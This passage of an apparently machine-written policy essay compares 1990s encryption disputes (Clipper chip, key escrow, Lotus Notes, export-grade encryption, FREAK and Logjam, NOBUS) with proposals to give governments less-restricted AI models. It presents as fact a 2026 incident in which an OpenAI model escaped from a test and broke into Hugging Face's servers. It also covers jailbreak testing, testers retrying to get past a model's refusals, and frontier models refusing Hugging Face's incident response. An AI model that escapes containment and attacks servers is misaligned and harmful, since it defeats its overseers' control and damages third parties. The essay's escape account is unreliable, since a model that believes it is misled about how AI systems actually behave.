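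Secrecy also made it harder to win trust. The government invited a few outside experts to examine Skipjack, and they found no hidden way in and no shortcut for breaking it, but other cryptographers had to take their word for it. According to the committee's report, a secret design is also hard to protect in a chip that millions of people own, because some of them might take it apart. Estimates of the cost of doing so without destroying the chip ranged from the budget of a good university laboratory to $50 million.

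Almost all the public comments on the draft standard were hostile. In the notice adopting it, NIST (1994) reported that seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals had objected that the details of the escrow system were missing. A member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free". NIST replied that the standard was technical.

Some of the distrust had specific grounds. The Treasury, which held one component of every key, also had investigators who could conduct wiretaps. Both key-holding agencies answered to the president, and critics remembered that earlier White Houses had tried to use the tax authorities against political enemies. If officials broke the procedures for releasing keys, the person they had wiretapped could not use the violation to get the evidence excluded.

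People who wanted encryption without escrow had plenty of choice. PGP, a program for encrypting messages and files, was free to download, and by 1997 there were more than 800 encryption products worldwide. Foreign governments were unlikely to buy a phone whose makers had announced that the US government could decrypt its calls, and foreign companies had similar reasons to hesitate.

The sales figures cannot show how much each of these causes mattered, because they don't separate potential buyers who refused to pay $1,000 from those who distrusted the Treasury. Blaze thinks his discovery may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the cost of hardware and the danger of a growing database of keys would have ended it anyway. The timing supports him at least on cost, since software encryption was about to undercut any special chip, however well designed.

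Escrow had better prospects inside the government. The NSA sought 750,000 cards with the escrow feature for a Defense Department messaging system. The National Research Council saw few problems with government agencies holding the keys to government work, where the employer has a claim to the data. It also accepted that Clipper would protect callers better than an ordinary unencrypted phone, and that requests for keys would leave a record that might deter illegal wiretaps. But the same phone would be more secure without escrow, and the committee thought users should make that trade-off for themselves. It urged the government to "promote and encourage the widespread use of cryptography".

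Officials tried again with "key recovery", under which private companies could hold the keys, and offered easier export licences for products that included it. They had given up on this too by the end of the decade.

### The case against any escrow system

A longer checksum, a published cipher and independent key holders could have made Clipper better, but *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) argued that most of the danger would remain. The paper, which Blaze wrote with ten others, based its analysis on what governments wanted rather than on one design. They wanted fast access to calls and stored data, anywhere in the world, without the user's knowledge.

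One argument against key escrow was its complexity, starting with the number of participants. More than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone might ask for keys. For each request, a key holder would have to confirm that the person asking was really a police officer, that the court order was genuine and covered this user and this period, and that the key went only to the right place. US rules allowed two hours for all of this, at any time of day, so a clerk with doubts about a request would have little time to look into them.

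Checking identity electronically relies on digital signatures, which also depend on keys. A thief who obtained a police officer's signature key could sign convincing requests for many other keys.

Abelson and colleagues pointed out that Clipper had weaknesses even though it was designed by the NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world. They concluded that escrow is unusually hard to build. NIST's account weakens this example somewhat, since it describes the checksum as a known compromise rather than the design failure the critics saw. But the compromise arose because the access field had to satisfy police, phone companies and chip makers at once, which is the kind of difficulty the critics had in mind.

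They also worried that escrow would concentrate keys in one place. Without escrow, a spy who wants the secrets of a thousand companies has to attack each one. A key holder that serves them all is a single target worth a great deal of effort. Each encrypted message would also carry a pointer showing where to find its key. Splitting keys between several holders makes theft harder, but it at least doubles the holders' costs, and someone still has to put the whole key together for the police.

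Escrow also prevents a useful precaution called forward secrecy, in which two devices create a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends. A thief who later steals everything on both devices still cannot decrypt a recording of that call, because the key no longer exists. Under escrow, somebody has to keep a way to decrypt the recording so that the police can do so later.

An international system adds conflicts of jurisdiction. Other countries would want key holders on their own territory, under their own laws, and one country's police might use their access to help its companies spy on competitors. In 2015, after British and American leaders had called for access to encrypted messages, most of the same authors returned to the question in *Keys Under Doormats*. They asked whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access, and who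 would decide which governments respected the law enough to take part.

The later report also described a new technical problem. Many modern systems use one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An agency that obtained such a key could forge messages as well as read them, which would make the messages less reliable as evidence.

These arguments are strongest against the system that governments were asking for in 1997. They are weaker against narrower schemes, such as slow, in-person access to phones that the police have already seized, which would need neither two-hour access nor thousands of key holders. Both reports showed that escrow creates ways for keys to leak, but neither estimated how often that would happen or how the harm would compare with that of crimes left unsolved.

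### Replies from the defenders

Denning and Smid defended Clipper by arguing that court-authorised interception had been essential against organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption without escrow would put criminals' calls beyond the reach of any court. They responded to concerns about abuse by saying that banks and missile crews had long relied on two people each holding part of a secret. They added that no official would need to see a key, because the machines handled the keys in encrypted form.

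Denning and the other outside reviewers were right about the strength of the Skipjack cipher. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, and no practical shortcut for breaking the full version has become public. However, the reviewers' finding did not address most of the public's objections, which were about who would hold the keys.

The prediction that police would lose vital evidence looked wrong at first. Blaze noted that the US courts' annual statistics for 2010 listed 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them and still got the evidence each time. He thought police had adapted by targeting the computers at either end of a conversation, where the text is readable. But few people in 2010 used messaging apps that encrypted everything by default, and the statistics for later years recorded many more wiretaps that investigators could not decrypt. The figures also leave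 out seized phones and cases in which police never applied for a wiretap because they expected it to be useless.

Other defenders changed the design. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed partial escrow in 1995. In the National Research Council's example, a user deposits 216 bits of a 256-bit key. Police who obtain those bits must still guess the remaining 40, which takes computing time for every key. The work would be manageable for one suspect but burdensome for a whole population. A thief who stole the deposited bits would have to do the same guessing. The protection shrinks as computers get faster, though, and a user cannot add private bits to a message that someone recorded ten years ago.

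In November 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published six principles for exceptional access. Under these principles, governments should seek such access only with a legitimate need and legal authorisation. Investigators should keep adapting their methods to new technology and should not expect to succeed every time. No scheme should give a government unlimited access to users' data or fundamentally change the trust between a company and its customers. The last principle was transparency.

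Levy and Robinson also sketched a method that needs no store of keys. In an encrypted group chat, the company's servers tell each phone who the members are, and the phone encrypts its messages so that every member can read them. With a warrant, the company could silently add an investigator as an extra member. This would not weaken the cipher or affect people outside that conversation. Levy and Robinson compared it to the old practice of clipping a listening device to a suspect's telephone line.

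This proposal answers the argument about concentrated targets better than Clipper did. But in May 2019, 47 companies, civil society groups and security experts argued in an open letter that it moved the weakness elsewhere. Apps normally tell users when someone joins a chat, and some let users check one another's keys. The company would have to make its app hide the new member and deceive anyone who checked. Every user's app would then include that ability, and an intruder or another government could try to use it. On this view, the proposal broke its own principle about trust. Levy described it as a hypothetical starting point for discussion, and GCHQ did not publish a working design that could be used to test the objection.

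### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government has since relied on legal orders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to help with authorised surveillance. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

When Britain used this power on Apple, the company withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users instead of building a way into it. Apple holds the keys to the backups and photos of people without that setting, so it can comply with a valid order. Investigators therefore stood to gain much of the access that escrow was supposed to provide, without anyone having to design an escrow system. But British users, the great majority of whom will never interest the police, also lost a protection against thieves and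 dishonest insiders.

The case also supports the warnings about jurisdiction. According to press reports, the first order covered users worldwide, and the second, issued after American officials objected, covered only British users. A dispute about British police powers had become a diplomatic negotiation, and the company's home country strongly influenced the outcome.

The process went badly by the standard of Levy and Robinson's last principle. The public waited 21 months after Apple withdrew the setting for confirmation that a notice existed. No court has yet ruled on whether the demand is lawful, so the limits of the legal power to demand exceptional access to iCloud in Britain remain unsettled.

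### Lessons that can be tested

Few private buyers will voluntarily choose a product with government access while comparable products without it are legal and cheap. The failures of Clipper and the key recovery schemes that followed fit this claim. A single product with government access that won most of a private market without a mandate or subsidy would be strong evidence against it.

Users who hold the enforcement mechanism and can test it without limit will get past it once evasion is worth more to them than the effort of trying. Anyone can check this before a product goes on sale by using Blaze's method, which is to measure the time per attempt and multiply it by the average number of attempts needed.

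Independent researchers who have a working copy of a system will publish ways around its controls that the designers had not disclosed. NIST maintained that the designers already knew about the checksum search, but the public learned how easy it was from Blaze. One case is weak evidence for this claim. A government could test it cheaply by giving each new system to outside researchers before adopting it and comparing their findings with the official documents.

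When one government demands access to a product sold worldwide, other governments will intervene. The Apple case supports this for the United States, which had a large company and its citizens' data at stake. A harder test would be whether any other government objected or asked for the same access after an order against a small company with users in many countries.

The most serious prediction about escrow, that someone would steal the stored keys or misuse them on a large scale, was never fairly tested. Clipper's two agencies held keys for a few thousand phones that hardly any criminal used, so the absence of theft or misuse would prove little. Later breaches of interception systems are better evidence. Testing escrow itself would mean counting improper releases per million keys in a system that people actually used, and no government has run such a system for the general public.

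## How far encryption policy is a guide to AI access

The case against exceptional access to encrypted messages did not depend on Clipper's particular faults, and several writers now apply it to AI models. It has four premises:

1. A small group has to hold the special access.
2. What a small group holds will eventually leak, or someone in the group will abuse it.
3. The harm falls on everyone.
4. The gain is small, because the state's adversaries can use something else.

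If all four are true, the state should do without the access. None of them applies to AI exactly as written, because an AI model does a different job from a key.

### What the premises would mean for AI

Under Clipper, the small group with special access was the key holders and the investigators who could ask them for keys. For a government variant, it is the provider's engineers, the contractor that installs the model and the officials who use it. Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, an essay from the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, lists several things this group could hold: a specially trained copy of the model, a setting that changes what it refuses, a deployment that bypasses limits on its tools, and access that skips logging. If the variant differs from the public model only in its contract, there is nothing new to steal.

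Some people will have full access to frontier models whatever governments do. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, pointed out that people inside AI companies have full access to models that the public can use only through a restricted service. The Clipper chip would have created a new store of encryption keys, whereas a less restricted government model would give more people, in more places, a capability that some already have. An argument based on leaks therefore has to be about the added risk, which depends on how well the new holders guard what they get.

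For a stolen model to do much damage, the theft also has to happen while the model is still better than what the thief could get elsewhere, so an eventual leak is not enough. An official with a valid login, however, could abuse the model without stealing it, even if security against outsiders were perfect.

A stolen model could harm a wider range of people than stolen escrow keys would have. The keys would have exposed people who used the escrowed product, whereas a criminal with the model could attack a hospital that had never bought any AI. But the theft increases the harm only to the extent that the model lets the criminal do more than they could already.

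The premise about adversaries changes most. Escrow helped the police only if a suspect used an escrowed phone, but an agency benefits from an AI model by using it. An analyst can ask Claude to translate a drug dealer's messages whichever chatbot the dealer uses. To show that an agency would gain little from a less restricted model, a critic would have to show that the public version does the agency's work nearly as well. There is a little evidence of this. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Galligan quotes, said in February 2026 that Anthropic's safeguards on classified networks had never been triggered in actual use. If so, removing them would have gained the Pentagon little up to that point, although staff who knew the terms may not have tried what was forbidden.

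If adversaries already have equally capable, unrestricted models, a leak does less harm and the state has more reason to want such a model itself. Under escrow, adversaries had alternatives, which made the scheme pointless, yet law-abiding customers' keys could still be stolen. The existence of alternatives was the strongest argument against Clipper, but it supports a government variant. A critic can still reply that while a rival state may have its own frontier model, a criminal gang does not and would gain a great deal from a stolen one.

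### Where a government variant differs from escrow

Key escrow would have put the same weakness into every customer's phone. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, argue in *From Clipper Chips to Claude* that AI has the same problem because changing a safety design for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities for all users. That doesn't follow if the government has a separate model on a separate network. Claude Gov's looser training doesn't change what commercial Claude refuses.

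The lawyers' claim is more plausible when the government and the public share a system. Suppose a provider runs one model for everybody and uses an account setting to control whose requests skip the filters. Anyone who steals a government user's password, or finds a flaw in how the setting is checked, can then skip the filters too.

Lee and colleagues also discuss the FBI's demand that Apple write a special operating system to get past the protections on one iPhone. That system would have been closer to a government variant than Clipper was, because other customers' phones would not have changed. Apple replied that nobody could reliably contain such a tool once it existed. Because the FBI dropped the case, no court settled the legal question and nobody tested Apple's prediction.

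The two kinds of access also serve different purposes. Escrow was useful only for reading private communications. An agency can use a model to translate a foreign tank manual or find a fault in its own software, and the model processes private messages only if someone supplies them. But a model does reduce the labor of reading them. A thousand hours of recorded calls are fairly private in practice if no analyst has time to listen to them, and a model could remove that protection.

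Encryption was also easy to copy. The software vendor Beeble recounts that while US officials were investigating Phil Zimmermann over the export of PGP, the encryption program he wrote, he printed its source code in a book, which the First Amendment protected. A reader abroad could type in the code and have the whole program. A model with a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page, but at one byte per weight it fits in a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 minutes. The main obstacle to copying it is that the provider keeps the file to itself.

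A developer can withdraw an AI model as long as it stays on the developer's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of a US government order in June 2026. No official in 1996 could have done that to the encryption program PGP, because users had their own copies. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of an AI model either, and Anthropic cannot switch off the Claude models on the Pentagon's own systems.

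Finally, a stolen model probably loses its value faster than a stolen key. A key that leaks in 2026 can open a message from 2006, which may be just as embarrassing as when it was sent. A model stolen in 2026 will probably be weaker than the models anyone can download a few years later. Some of the damage would last longer, though. For example, someone could keep a pathogen recipe they got from the model while it was still ahead.

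### Export-grade encryption

Export controls are a closer comparison than escrow, because under them some customers got the full product and others a weaker one. By the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken what they sold abroad. Netscape, for example, released a browser with 128-bit keys for the American market and one with 40-bit keys for export. According to the National Research Council, the division was even stricter before the 1970s, when the most advanced cryptographic techniques were classified and largely limited to military, diplomatic and intelligence use.

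Strong encryption reached people abroad despite US export controls. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that they could easily get past the checks on downloads, or write the strong version themselves. Some American companies hired foreign programmers to build their encryption because importing it was easier than exporting it.

The comparison is also limited because the two kinds of restriction affect users differently. A foreign bank's 40-bit browser in 1996 left the bank itself exposed, because the encryption was kept weak so that US intelligence could read foreign traffic. The limits on a public AI model mostly protect other people from the user, and a bank today loses nothing when its chatbot refuses to design a nerve agent.

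A chatbot's refusal to examine an attack on a bank may do some harm. *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its servers by an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. The commercial frontier models it tried first would not process the attack commands, so it finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. For Hugging Face, the refusals were the same kind of defect as a short encryption key. The case supports giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but it does not support reserving that model for governments, because Hugging Face is a private company.

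### The Lotus Notes compromise

Lotus sold Notes, a program for office email and shared documents, in a North American Edition and an International Edition. US rules generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which were no longer safe. In December 1995 a Massachusetts company reported cracking such a key in under eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to a note in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

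In January 1996, Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, announced a way round the limit. The International Edition would have 64-bit keys, like the American one, but the US government would get "exclusive access" to 24 of those bits. An anonymous poster copied the announcement to a mailing list as *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996).

Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, explains how it worked. Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each piece of data it encrypted. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key from the government, and attached the result to the data. The NSA held the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits and had to guess only the other 40. The two searches compare as follows:

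| | Keys to search | Time at a billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| Everyone else | 2^64, about 18 billion billion | About 585 years |

The NSA had to search 2^40 keys instead of 2^64, which made its search 16,777,216 times shorter. It still had to repeat the search for every new key. Keys used to prove a user's identity had no such attachment, so the scheme did not make impersonation easier.

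Lotus also had to stop users from deleting the attachment. The recipient's copy of Notes already had the full key, so it could repeat the encryption of the 24 bits and refuse to open the data if the result didn't match. Blaze's method of guessing until a value passed would not have worked against this check. But Notes was software, and Kaufman acknowledged that somebody who altered both the sender's and the recipient's copies could remove the attachment.

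The check could have let an eavesdropper recover the 24 bits by encrypting all 16.8 million possible values with the public key and seeing which one matched the attachment. The eavesdropper, like the NSA, would then have only the other 40 bits left to find. To prevent this, Notes had to mix random padding into the attachment and send that padding to the recipient in encrypted form.

Critics noticed that every copy of the program contained the same government key. A newsletter that Edwards (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Lotus key breaking?* called it a single point of failure. Two years later, Cordian (1998) asked on the same list whether anyone would extract the public key and post it. The public key alone would not have opened any messages, but a leak of the private key would have let anybody do what the NSA could.

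Even then, foreign customers would have been left with 40 bits of protection, which is what the export rules allowed them in the first place. The deal could hardly leave them worse off than the old export edition had, but it gave them 24 fewer bits of protection than the American edition, against the NSA from the first day and against everyone after a leak. Ozzie told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution".

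The choice of baseline matters just as much for AI. The theft of a government variant looks disastrous if nobody else would have had the capability, but much less so if the thief could have downloaded a similar model.

AI has no counterpart to the figure of 16.8 million. The closest measure is the time a skilled attacker needs to get past a public model's safeguards, such as the 1,000 hours that testers spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. That protection can disappear suddenly, because a published jailbreak may work for every user until the provider fixes it. Breaking one Notes message, by contrast, didn't help an attacker break the next.

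### FREAK and Logjam

The US government relaxed its export rules around 2000, but the weak encryption they had required was still in use on the web in 2015. When a browser and a website set up a secure connection, the browser lists the kinds of encryption it can use, and the site picks one. In the 1990s American sites needed to serve foreign browsers, so their software included weak "export-grade" options alongside the strong ones. After the rules changed, many operators and programmers left the weak options in place so that old software would still work.

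In March 2015 researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker controls part of the network between a browser and a website. When the browser asks for normal RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to ask for the export version, and the site sends back a 512-bit RSA key. A correctly written browser would reject this key because it didn't ask for export encryption, but a bug made many browsers accept it.

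An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. *Attack of the week* reports that the researchers could do this for a 512-bit key in about 7.5 hours, using $104 of rented computing. Many sites created one export key when the server started and reused it until the next restart. A single calculation could therefore open every vulnerable connection the attacker intercepted before the restart.

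Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to find out how many sites still accepted the export option. Among servers whose security certificates browsers trust, the share fell from 36.7% on 3 March to 6.5% within about a week, largely because a few companies that deliver web pages for many customers changed their settings. Among the million most popular domains, it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

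The NSA's public website was also vulnerable, and the researchers used it for their demonstration. Akamai, an outside company, ran the site, so this was not a break-in at the agency. But the weak option now endangered American users, whom the export rules had always allowed to use strong encryption.

The Logjam attack followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes how it targeted Diffie-Hellman, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, using a large prime number that the server chooses. Logjam didn't need a browser bug. The server signed its numbers, but the signature didn't cover which kind of encryption they were for, so an attacker could ask for the export version and present the server's weak 512-bit numbers to the browser as ordinary ones.

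Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and sites rarely chose their own. After a week of calculations on one common 512-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues could break individual connections that used it in about a minute each. Of the top million sites with secure connections, 8.4% accepted the export option, and two primes accounted for 92% of those. The more common prime first appeared in Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, years after the US had relaxed its rules. Adrian and colleagues also found that 14.8% of the servers they scanned for one common email protocol were vulnerable.

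These figures count servers that were open to attack, not people who were attacked. The export rules were also only one cause of the weakness, along with the browser bug, the incomplete signature and 15 years of poor maintenance. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the rules had weakened the design of web security enough to harm users of modern encryption. *Attack of the week* goes further and calls encryption backdoors "never worth it". FREAK and Logjam cannot show that, because they don't reveal what the NSA gained from the weak keys. They do show that a deliberately weak option in shared software can long outlast the policy behind it.

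For AI, the equivalent would be an exemption for government users inside a system that the public also uses. If the filters let through any request with a government marker, an attacker might forge the marker, much as attackers using FREAK forged a request for export encryption. The exemption could also stay in the code after the contract ended. A separate government model has no such exemption, although old copies could remain on a closed network after officials forgot about them.

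### The comparison in 2026

Galligan treats a less restricted Claude for the Pentagon as a backdoor that others will steal or demand for themselves. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because a cipher's protection is exact while a model's safeguards are fuzzy and can fail. He thinks this makes the problem worse, since every agency and government will push for its own exception to rules that already look negotiable. This political prediction is weaker than the technical argument against key escrow. Anthropic had been making exceptions for the US government since 2024, and it still refused to give up its last two bans in 2026.

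Galligan has a better answer to the claim that the Pentagon wanted only new contract terms. He argues that once a contract permits every lawful use, officials will cite it whenever the model refuses, and demand a model that refuses less. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" shows that it also wanted to change a model's behaviour.

Van Valkenburgh and colleagues, who work at the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, take a different lesson from Clipper. They write that criminals and hostile states were never going to use a phone the government could tap, and that attackers likewise will not use AI models that refuse to attack, so limits restrict only defenders. They propose publishing powerful models for everyone, which would leave no special version for the state. On threats, LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) similarly advises companies to assume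 that attackers already have equivalent AI, regardless of export rules.

Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues from 1990s encryption policy that governments cannot embargo mathematics that is already public. Its main evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale while Anthropic's models were shut off. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, though an early version of Mythos succeeded more often. But GPT-5.5 was also hosted by an American company, and its weights were no more public than Claude's, so Washington could have restricted it too. The example shows that the order was incomplete, but not that such orders cannot work.

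Foreign open-weight models are better evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Those figures measure popularity, which depends on price as well as ability. Still, the American government cannot recall a model that people in other countries have already downloaded.

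Other writers think that AI is easier to control than encryption was. The security company Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back, This Time Over AI Models* complains that attackers were "never going to be the ones filing for the export license", but concedes that a model served from a company's computers has a real chokepoint. A sponsored article on the site of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says that the encryption dispute was over whether a technology could leave the country, whereas a cloud service can be withdrawn altogether.

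Leicht's *Locked Down* makes the fullest case that states can control access to AI in a way they could not with encryption. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, advanced chips and heavy investment, and governments can put pressure on all of these. The companies also need goodwill from the state, which relies on them to keep its strategic lead. A government could also use its best models to watch for rivals and monitor chip use, which might strengthen its control over time. Leicht dislikes this prospect and wants Congress, civilian agencies and outside testers to share the power before intelligence agencies take all of it.

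Much of the disagreement is about chips. Leicht's argument works well for American companies, which delayed releases in 2026 when Washington asked. It works for foreign companies only if chip controls keep them behind. Foreign Policy In Focus has doubts about controlling software but accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment slowed China down. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap narrowed anyway during three years of controls. Howard argued in 2023 that limits on computing power were unenforceable because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model. However, the Chinese models that now compete with American ones come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

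Anyone who distrusted Clipper could download PGP instead. If Leicht is right, the history of encryption is misleading on this important point, because a citizen shut out of the best AI models would have no equivalent to download, and the state's advantage could last for as long as it controlled the chips.

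## The argument that the state needs an advantage

In June 2026 President Trump promised that the United States would secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He made the promise in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for military and intelligence agencies. It concerns an advantage over rival states, not over American citizens. Trump complained that the public had better models than officials did, and he gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI in order to close that gap.

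The state gains an advantage over citizens if an official's model will break into a computer and the public's model refuses. Supporters of allowing this argue that some tasks that are crimes for a private person are lawful duties of the state, so a refusal that suits the public can be wrong for an official. They also argue that rival states will not restrict their own models, and that people who defend computer networks need the newest models before attackers get them. They add that refusals delay officials, and that delays in a war can lead to deaths. They conclude that providers should give the state models that refuse less, and supply them early.

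### What officials have asked for

Breaking into computers is the clearest example of an act that is a crime for most people but a duty for some government agencies. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to do it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that by August the NSA was testing whether a version of Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA can't do that work with a model that refuses all such requests, but a model that grants them to everyone would help the people Trump wants prosecuted. This justifies exceptions only for agencies that have the duty in question, so it doesn't entitle a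 tax inspector to a model that writes attacks.

The premise about rivals is harder to check. Trump wrote in the memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gave no examples. Chinese companies do sometimes restrict access to their models. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By October researchers were classifying GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the restriction had only delayed its release. A company's release schedule also doesn't show what limits the Chinese military puts on its own use of AI. Even without proof, the US government has to plan for rivals with unrestricted models. This is a reason to want a capable model for defence and for spying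 abroad, but it is irrelevant to whether officials should be free to monitor Americans.

There is little evidence that refusals have delayed the state's work. Trump wrote of "time-sensitive" missions but gave no case in which a refusal had delayed one. Gregory Allen said that Anthropic's safeguards on classified networks had never been triggered, which suggests that they caused no delays there, at least up to February 2026. The best-documented delay of 2026 happened at a private company, Hugging Face, during a break-in in July.

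Many of officials' requests are for fast, reliable access to AI models rather than for fewer restrictions on them. Government Executive (2026) linked the memorandum to a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. Trump told agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay", to buy from several suppliers, and to make sure that no company could disable or secretly alter a model that troops depended on. Agencies must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies.

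In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies the agency was talking to or what kind of access it wanted. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. A provider could meet most of these demands with the public version, if it delivered it promptly and in a form that nobody could switch off. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" went further, because it concerned how the model behaves.

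### Nobody but us

American intelligence agencies have long decided which advantages are safe to keep by asking whether "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can exploit a given weakness or capability. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* explains why they came to need this test. In the Second World War the Germans used one cipher machine, Enigma, and the Americans used another, SIGABA, so the Allies could attack Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today governments, terrorists and ordinary people use the same phones and operating systems. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and keeps it secret, it can break into a foreign army's computers, but anyone else who finds the flaw can break into American ones. Under NOBUS, the agencies get a flaw fixed if others could use it and keep it secret if only the United States could.

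Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said that when the agency found a security weakness, it had to judge "who else can do this?" If exploiting the weakness took "four acres of Cray" supercomputers, he thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get it fixed.

Some NOBUS advantages depend on money, such as the ability to break the large primes that many Diffie-Hellman systems share. Buchanan cites an estimate that a machine costing several hundred million dollars could break about one such prime a year. Breaking one would expose two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, and breaking another would expose about a fifth of secure web traffic. Buchanan could not establish that the NSA had done this, but its budget of more than $10 billion would have covered the cost.

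Other advantages depend on secrecy. The NSA put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Anyone who knew about the back door could decrypt messages that relied on the method, so the NSA had this advantage to itself only until someone else found out.

An agency applying the NOBUS test has to guess what foreign agencies can do in secret, and it has an interest in underestimating them. Buchanan thought in 2017 that the approach was quickly losing its value as adversaries became more sophisticated. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey examined flaws in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet products that the NSA had kept secret. Since January 2014, US policy had been to disclose new flaws unless an agency successfully argued for keeping them, and Healey concluded that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed"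 the ones he examined.

For a model without refusals, Hayden's question is whether anyone else can run an equally capable model that doesn't refuse. Money is a weaker barrier here than it was for breaking primes. Training a frontier model takes acres of computers, but once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, running it is cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what a long simulated attack on a company network cost with different models. It cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, it cost $1.19, though that model completed fewer steps. An advantage based on refusals can therefore pass the NOBUS test only until a comparable open-weight model appears.

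AI also makes it riskier to keep software flaws secret. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, alongside GLM-5.3. Any agency that had kept one of these flaws secret because it expected nobody else to find it would have been mistaken.

### How long the advantage lasts

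Suppose a provider releases a frontier model in two versions. The government's version will plan an attack on a computer network, while the public version always refuses and nobody finds a jailbreak. A criminal gang then has to wait until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. That model's refusals will hardly slow the gang, which can train them away. Testers at AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. The government's advantage therefore lasts about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

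*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the lag in October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores from an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

By this estimate, the gang catches up in July. If the government received the model 30 days early, on 2 December, its advantage would last seven to eight months instead of six to seven, or about 15% longer.

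The extra month is worth more than its length suggests because nobody else outside the company has the model during those 30 days, so the advantage doesn't depend on refusals working. If somebody published a lasting jailbreak on 1 January, the government would still have its 30-day head start but would lose the rest of its advantage.

Other estimates give a shorter lag, so adding 30 days would lengthen it by a larger proportion. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A Lyptus Research study of offensive hacking found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in general ability and Amazon's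 Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Subject | Lag | Increase from 30 days' early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 14–16% |
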